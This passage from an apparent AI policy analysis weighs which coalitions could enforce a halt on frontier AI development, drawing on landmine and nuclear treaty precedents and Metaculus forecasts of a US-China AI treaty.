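Using the estimate of 75 percent of compute for the United States and 10 percent for China, different coalitions would cover very different shares.

| Coalition | Share of AI compute |
|---|---|
| Everyone except China | 90% |
| The United States and China | 85% |
| Everyone except the United States | 25% |
| Everyone except the United States and China | 15% |

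A halt could start without China, and the American lead would give diplomats some time to persuade China to join. Kokotajlo suggests a milder version, in which the United States regulates first and then invites China. A halt without the United States would not cover most frontier developers.

Some campaigners hope middle powers could start a coalition anyway. Similar efforts have had mixed results. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines went ahead without the United States, China and Russia, and has helped make the weapons much less acceptable. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty prohibiting them. A landmine ban saves lives in each country that joins, but a superintelligence built outside the coalition would also endanger the countries inside it.

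Middle powers could still prepare by building the equipment for inspections, agreeing to track the chips they export, and signing a treaty that takes effect only when the United States and China join. The treaty's conditions for taking effect would need care. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can't enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and some still haven't, although its network of monitoring stations already works. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A would instead begin with the United States and China and later add every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

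### Forecasts of a treaty

The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on whether the US and China will both have signed a treaty "that controls or monitors AI development" before a given year (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, 2024). In July 2025, forecasters put the chance at 19 percent before 2030, 30 percent before 2035 and 40 percent before 2040.

These figures are much too high for a halt, because a treaty that only made companies report large training runs would also count. If one in five qualifying treaties imposed a halt, which is a guess, the chance of a halt would be about 4 percent before 2030 and 8 percent before 2040.

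The forecast also predates the attack on Hugging Face, the company leaders' calls for a slowdown and all of this year's summits. Those events make some kind of agreement more likely, but so far the two governments have agreed only to talk, to warn each other about accidents and to keep people in charge of their weapons.
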